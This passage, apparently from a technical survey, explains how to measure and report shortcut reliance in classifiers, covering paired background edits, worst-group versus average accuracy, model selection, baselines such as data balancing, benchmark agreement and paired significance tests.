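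A large gap is equally ambiguous. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, point out that a subset with many errors may reflect one shortcut, several, or a lack of evidence for the right answer. The types of errors can help distinguish these explanations. Şimşek and colleagues looked at images that their networks confidently agreed on but misclassified. Some had a background typical of another class, such as a plane over the sea, where a ship would be more typical. If a model labels such planes as ships and not as trucks or frogs, the sea is a likely cause. Errors spread evenly over the other classes would suggest that the images are hard to classify.

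### Changing the shortcut within one example

The most direct way to test whether a background matters is to change only the background. Paired edits do this by making two versions of each photograph, one with an aligned background and one with a conflicting background. Both subsets then contain the same birds with the same labels, so differences in difficulty, label noise and class mix largely cancel.

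Pairs also contain information that the two scores lose. Here are two invented models tested on the same 100 photographs:

| Result for each photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with both backgrounds | 58 | 50 |
| Right only with the aligned background | 32 | 40 |
| Right only with the conflicting background | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong with both backgrounds | 8 | 0 |

Both models score 90% and 60%, so every gap measure gives them the same result. But changing the background affected whether model A was right on 34 photographs and whether model B was right on 50. The absolute gap is the net effect, which is 32 − 2 = 30 points for model A and 40 − 10 = 30 points for model B. If changing the background made 20 of a model's right answers wrong and 20 of its wrong answers right (the middle rows), its gap would be zero even though 40% of its results depended on the background.

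*Can't Find Waldo* uses a related measure to separate sensitivity to a change in resolution from general ability. It tracks how accuracy changes with resolution on the images a model got right at full resolution. For model A, the equivalent figure is 58 out of 90, or 64%. Used alone, this measure can exaggerate the effect, because some of the first correct answers were lucky guesses that any change might turn into errors. The paper also uses the images the model first got wrong, which in a shortcut test would include the 2 photographs on which the model improved.

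Paired edits come closer to a causal test only if the edit changes nothing but the shortcut. Pasting alone lowered accuracy in ImageNet-9, so the fair comparison is between two pasted versions. A second aligned background is a useful control because it shows how often answers change when the edit adds no information about the label. A model may still use the cue even if its answers don't change, as Alavi's pictures with eight shortcuts showed.

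Researchers can also intervene inside the model. Achara and colleagues compared the model with one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the shortcut, and used the comparison to locate image regions whose influence matched either the task or the shortcut. Suppressing the task regions substantially lowered accuracy, while suppressing the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions generally reduced differences between groups. This method avoids pasted backgrounds, but it depends on finding the right regions.

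### What to report

A report should give both subset scores, because readers can calculate any of the gap measures from them but can't recover the scores from a gap. It should give them before and after any intervention, along with standard accuracy, the size of each subset and the score expected from guessing. For the original model in this section, that might read: "90% on 4,000 aligned examples (±0.9) and 60% on 1,000 conflicting ones (±3.0), with 84% overall and 50% expected by chance; absolute gap 30 points (±3.2)." If there are several training runs, the report should also give their spread next to these intervals.

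The report should also state the formula for the gap, how the researchers chose the subset, whether they fixed the split before seeing any scores, and which models they used to select examples. If it gives effective robustness, it should list the baseline models and plot the fit. Human scores and the class mix of each subset help readers judge how much of the gap could come from differences in difficulty or class balance. For paired edits, the four counts for each model (both versions correct, only the original correct, only the edit correct, neither correct) are more informative than the two accuracy percentages.

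## How to judge an intervention when the two scores disagree

Suppose an intervention lowers accuracy on aligned examples by L points and raises it on conflicting ones by G points. If a share q of the cases that the model meets in use are conflicting and the rest are aligned, then

change in overall accuracy = q × G − (1 − q) × L

The intervention raises overall accuracy when q is larger than L / (L + G). In the earlier example, accuracy goes from 90% to 86% on aligned examples and from 60% to 72% on conflicting ones, so L is 4, G is 12, and the break-even share is 4/16, or 25%. Overall accuracy falls by 2.4 points if 10% of real cases are conflicting and rises by 2.4 points if 40% are.

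The relevant share of conflicting cases is the share in actual use, which can differ greatly from the share in a test set. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training pictures and 50% of the test pictures are conflicting. Labeling a random sample of real cases gives an estimate. If 60 of 200 cases are conflicting, the estimate is 30% with a margin of about 6 points, which does not quite rule out a share below 25%. L and G are estimates too. If L is between 3 and 5 and G is between 9 and 15, the break-even share could be anywhere from 17% to 36%.

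Some interventions have a much higher break-even share. When Utama and colleagues used a product of experts to reduce BERT's reliance on telltale words, it lost about 6 points on easy MultiNLI examples and gained 3 on hard ones, so hard examples would have to make up about two-thirds of real cases for the intervention to break even. An intervention that lowers both scores, as Learned-Mixin did on GQA-OOD, is worse whatever the share of hard examples.

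Some errors may also do more harm than others. If an error on a conflicting example does c times as much harm as one on an aligned example, the break-even share becomes L / (L + c × G). If c is 5, the break-even share in the example above falls from 25% to about 6%. For example, a model may detect a disease partly from marks that doctors add to a scan after diagnosis. The sick patients without a mark are undiagnosed, and missing them does the most harm. If false alarms and missed cases do different amounts of harm, L and G should be changes in average harm rather than accuracy, because accuracy counts both errors equally.

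### Worst-group or average accuracy

When the share of conflicting cases is unknown or likely to change, there is a good case for judging by worst-group accuracy. As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy can't fall below that of the worst group, whatever the mix. In the example, this minimum is 60% for the original model and 72% for the new one. The new model also has the smaller maximum regret. It is 4 points less accurate than the original if every case is aligned, while the original is 12 points less accurate if every case is conflicting. Worst-group accuracy also matters when the groups are groups of people, because a high average does not make up for failing one of them.

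Average accuracy reflects the errors people will actually meet, provided the test set has the same mix of groups as the data the model will be used on. Worst-group accuracy can hide large losses in other groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that its method raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 81.1% but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0%. Blond men, the worst group under ordinary training, make up 0.9% of the training photographs. With that mix, even perfect accuracy on blond men would correct fewer than one error per 100 photographs, while the method caused a net increase of more than seven.

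Worst-group accuracy is also a noisy measure, because the worst group is often small and taking the lowest of several scores tends to pick a group that scored low by chance. If four groups each have a true accuracy of 90% and 100 test examples, the lowest of the four scores will average about 87%.

One compromise is to set a minimum accuracy for every group and choose the model with the highest average accuracy among those that meet it. Another option is to plot both scores for every setting tried, as *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) does. If one method's best models have higher worst-group accuracy at every level of average accuracy, that method is better whichever measure one prefers. Comparing one model per method can't show this, because the two models may be at different points on the same trade-off.

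### Choosing which model to keep

Training produces many candidates, one for each combination of settings and each checkpoint (a copy saved during training), and researchers usually keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. If they use standard accuracy for this, they can discard the robust models that an intervention has produced. *Just Train Twice* compares the two ways of choosing for three methods that need no group labels in training. One of them, CVaR DRO, concentrates on the examples with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set:

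| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

With ordinary training, the model chosen by worst-group accuracy scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. All three methods scored lower than this when their models were chosen by average accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy tended to favour longer training and weaker penalties on large weights, but methods that give some examples extra weight need shorter training and stronger penalties. Where OOD accuracy falls as training continues, as in some of the Camelyon17 experiments, choosing the checkpoint with the highest standard accuracy also favours models with lower OOD accuracy.

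Methods described as working without group labels often still need them to choose the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method in its comparison uses group information for this choice. A small number of labels can be enough. Just Train Twice still scored 86.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds with about 120 labelled validation images, but its score was 76.0% with half as many.

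*DORO* (2021) proves that for any rule that selects a model without group labels, there are groups on which the chosen model is no better than the one with the highest average accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that some rules, such as choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, still work well on the groups researchers care about.

Choosing the model with the best score on the controlled subset tends to overstate its accuracy, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose 50 models all have a true accuracy of 80% on conflicting examples, and a researcher tests each on 100 such examples. If their errors are unrelated, the highest score will average about 89%. Models trained on the same data make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but there can be far more than 50 candidates. A search over 50 combinations of settings, with a checkpoint from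 each of 360 epochs, produces 18,000.

The remedy is to choose the model on one set of conflicting examples and report its score on another. This corrects for luck, but not for a method that exploits how the subset was built, as many methods did on VQA-CP. To detect that, the final test needs examples built differently. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method without a rule for choosing the model is incomplete, and it seems fair to treat the rule as part of the intervention.

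### Baselines that a new method has to beat

A gain also depends on what the new method is up against. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, gave every method the same search, with 50 random combinations of settings and five runs of each, and chose by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They included four simple ways to balance the data. One can sample the classes or groups equally often, or discard examples until they are all as small as the smallest. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

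| Training method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Classes sampled equally | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Classes cut to equal size | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Groups sampled equally | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
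| Groups cut to equal size | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where ordinary training reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% in *Just Train Twice*, probably in large part because of the wider search. In that paper, the method beat ordinary training by 14 points on Waterbirds and 34 on CelebA. In this comparison, it was level with ordinary training on Waterbirds and 4 points behind on CelebA, although its CelebA score varied a lot between runs. It kept a clear gain only on CivilComments.

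Cutting the groups to equal size did about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets, and each epoch took about an eighth of the time. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures for training. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the discarded data.

Group DRO was clearly better than balancing on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is a negation word. Balancing cuts all six groups to the size of the smallest, which leaves about 4% of the training set. That is a lot of data to lose for removing a shortcut that appears in few examples. The comparison covers only worst-group accuracy, so it does not show whether balancing reduced standard accuracy as much as it did on UrbanCars.

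A new method should have to beat well-tuned ordinary training and simple balancing, using the same pretrained network and the same amount of hyperparameter tuning. According to *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training depends strongly on model size and the class-balancing method, so a difference in either could be mistaken for the effect of an intervention.

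Research on OOD tests has had similar trouble. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best methods on seven image datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation, and Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, report that newer methods often still don't consistently beat ordinary training. The tests may partly explain this, because removing a shortcut can improve accuracy only a little where the shortcut still works. Salaudeen and colleagues believe shortcuts still work on most of these datasets.

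### Whether benchmarks agree

If two benchmarks both measure how well methods deal with shortcuts, they should rank the methods in roughly the same order. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) that they often don't. In Yang and colleagues' published scores, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in contexts such as grass, water or dim light. Across methods, worst-group accuracies on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

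Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- Ordinary training must fail on it, meaning that accuracy differs between groups.
- It must separate the methods by giving them different worst-group accuracies.
- It must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones, a property called convergent validity.

The last requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use K, which describes how much harder the shortcut makes the task for a given kind of model:

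K = log (likelihood of the worst group's labels under the reweighted model / likelihood of the same labels under the ordinary model)

The two models have the same architecture, but the reweighted one is trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. If the ordinary model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 on a worst-group example and the reweighted model gives it 0.6, that example contributes log 3, or 1.10. The published values are presumably averages per example, since they are so small. A high K means discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot, while a K near zero or below means the group is difficult for some other reason.

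As expected, in tests on altered versions of Waterbirds, K rose when the background matched the bird more often or when noise made the bird harder to see, and fell when noise obscured the background. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, had the same K as Waterbirds, 1.32. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so its worst groups are apparently hard for some reason other than a shortcut, which would explain why its results differ from those on Waterbirds.

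For each benchmark, Bell and colleagues then measured how quickly its agreement with the others falls as the difference in K grows. A steeper fall gives a higher agreement score. The spreads in the table are standard deviations of accuracy:

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
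| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNet-9 met none of the three requirements. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants met the first two but not the third. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants without a usable shortcut, so its failure suggests that the check works.

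The other two verdicts, on ImageNet-9 and MultiNLI, are less certain. Bell and colleagues used ImageNet-9 without labels for the backgrounds, so the methods could balance only the classes. Their result is therefore weak evidence about comparing accuracy on its pasted versions, as Xiao and colleagues did. Bell and colleagues warn that K is not comparable between text and image models, and MultiNLI is a text benchmark while most of the others use images. The requirements also have no fixed cut-offs. Animals vs. Plants passes the second with a spread of 2.96, while ImageNet-9 fails it with 2.16.

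Four methods did well fairly consistently: resampling, reweighting, group DRO, and retraining the last layer on balanced data. For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating its K and using whichever method is best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their trial, this gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets. But the gains over the next-best approach were about a point or less, and on MetaShift the advice cost almost 8 points. I would be wary

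 of relying on K alone to choose a method. The disagreement between benchmarks is the firmer result, and it is not limited to shortcuts. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found that language-model test questions on the same topic can rank models very differently, and sometimes in reverse.

### Comparing answers one by one

As in the earlier example of paired edits, opposite changes can cancel out in a real model's overall score. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested language models on questions from four benchmarks, both alone and preceded by about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words. They sampled 20 answers per question in each condition and calculated the change in each question's share of correct answers. Instability is the average size of this change, ignoring its direction. If one question goes from 90% to 50% and another from 30% to 70%, the average change is zero and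 the instability is 40 points.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the results included these:

| Model | Accuracy without the words | Average change | Instability | Average drop on the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
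| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Chance alone produces some instability, because the measure ignores the direction of each change and so opposite changes don't cancel. Zhang and colleagues estimated the instability due to chance by comparing random samples of the answers given without the extra words, then subtracted it. The questions affected differed from model to model, with an average correlation between models of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

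Meaningless words are not a shortcut, since they don't predict any answer, but the same cancellation can hide an intervention's effects. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), two models' overall scores stayed very stable when the worked examples in the prompt changed, even though about 30% of their individual answers flipped.

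The four counts used earlier for paired edits make such changes visible here too. They separate the examples that an intervention broke (right before, wrong after) from those it fixed (wrong before, right after). Here are two invented interventions that each lower accuracy on 500 aligned examples from 90% to 86%:

| Result for each example | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 420 | 385 |
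| Broken | 30 | 65 |
| Fixed | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong before and after | 40 | 5 |

McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models, looks only at the two middle rows:

χ² = (|broken − fixed| − 1)² / (broken + fixed)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Intervention A has 19²/40 = 9.0 and intervention B has 19²/110 = 3.3, so only A's loss is clearly larger than chance would explain. The 95% interval for the loss is 4 ± 2.5 points for A and 4 ± 4.1 points for B. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of examples would give a margin of 4.0 points for both.

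Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparison because models tend to find the same questions hard, so pairing gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them without additional testing. Miller also warns that standard errors should account for related questions. Doing so tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Several edited versions of one photograph need the same adjustment. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that ranking more than two models also requires a correction for the number of comparisons. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) applies such a correction to 36 comparisons per benchmark and reports the broken and fixed questions for each comparison.

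These tests account only for the choice of examples. Retraining a network with a different random seed also makes some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, so comparing two ordinary runs is a useful control. Looking at the examples the model newly gets wrong also helps. If most of them are aligned photographs in which the bird is barely visible, the model has probably lost a cue it needed. If the birds are clear, a better training method might have avoided the loss.

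### Shortcuts nobody has thought of

All of this assumes that the shortcut is known. A controlled subset tests one named cue, and a model may pass by switching to another, as BERT did on artificial datasets and image networks may have done on UrbanCars. L and G can then miss the model's reliance on the new shortcut, because that shortcut can work equally well on the aligned and the conflicting examples.

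A general OOD test requires no list of cues and is useful alongside a controlled subset, but it is a poor replacement for one. In the rankings that Štefánik and colleagues compared, some datasets revealed little about even the known shortcuts, so there is little reason to trust such a test with unknown ones.

Another reply is to search for the failures directly. OODSelect, the method from Salaudeen and colleagues described earlier, does this without anyone naming a cue. On the camera-trap pictures, the correlation between standard and OOD accuracy was 0.89 on all the test images and −0.77 on a selected 1,000 of them. The selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out included centered bobcats in daylight. On chest X-rays, the models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest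 area.

The largest subset the search found with a clearly negative correlation covered about half of the CivilComments test set but only 6% of PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The search needs hundreds or thousands of trained models, and it can miss a shortcut that all of them use to the same degree.

Defenders of known-shortcut tests can also point out that failing one is informative even if passing is not. The two approaches work best in sequence. Researchers can use a subset found by search to identify a possible cue, such as daylight in the camera-trap pictures, and then vary only that cue to test whether it is responsible.
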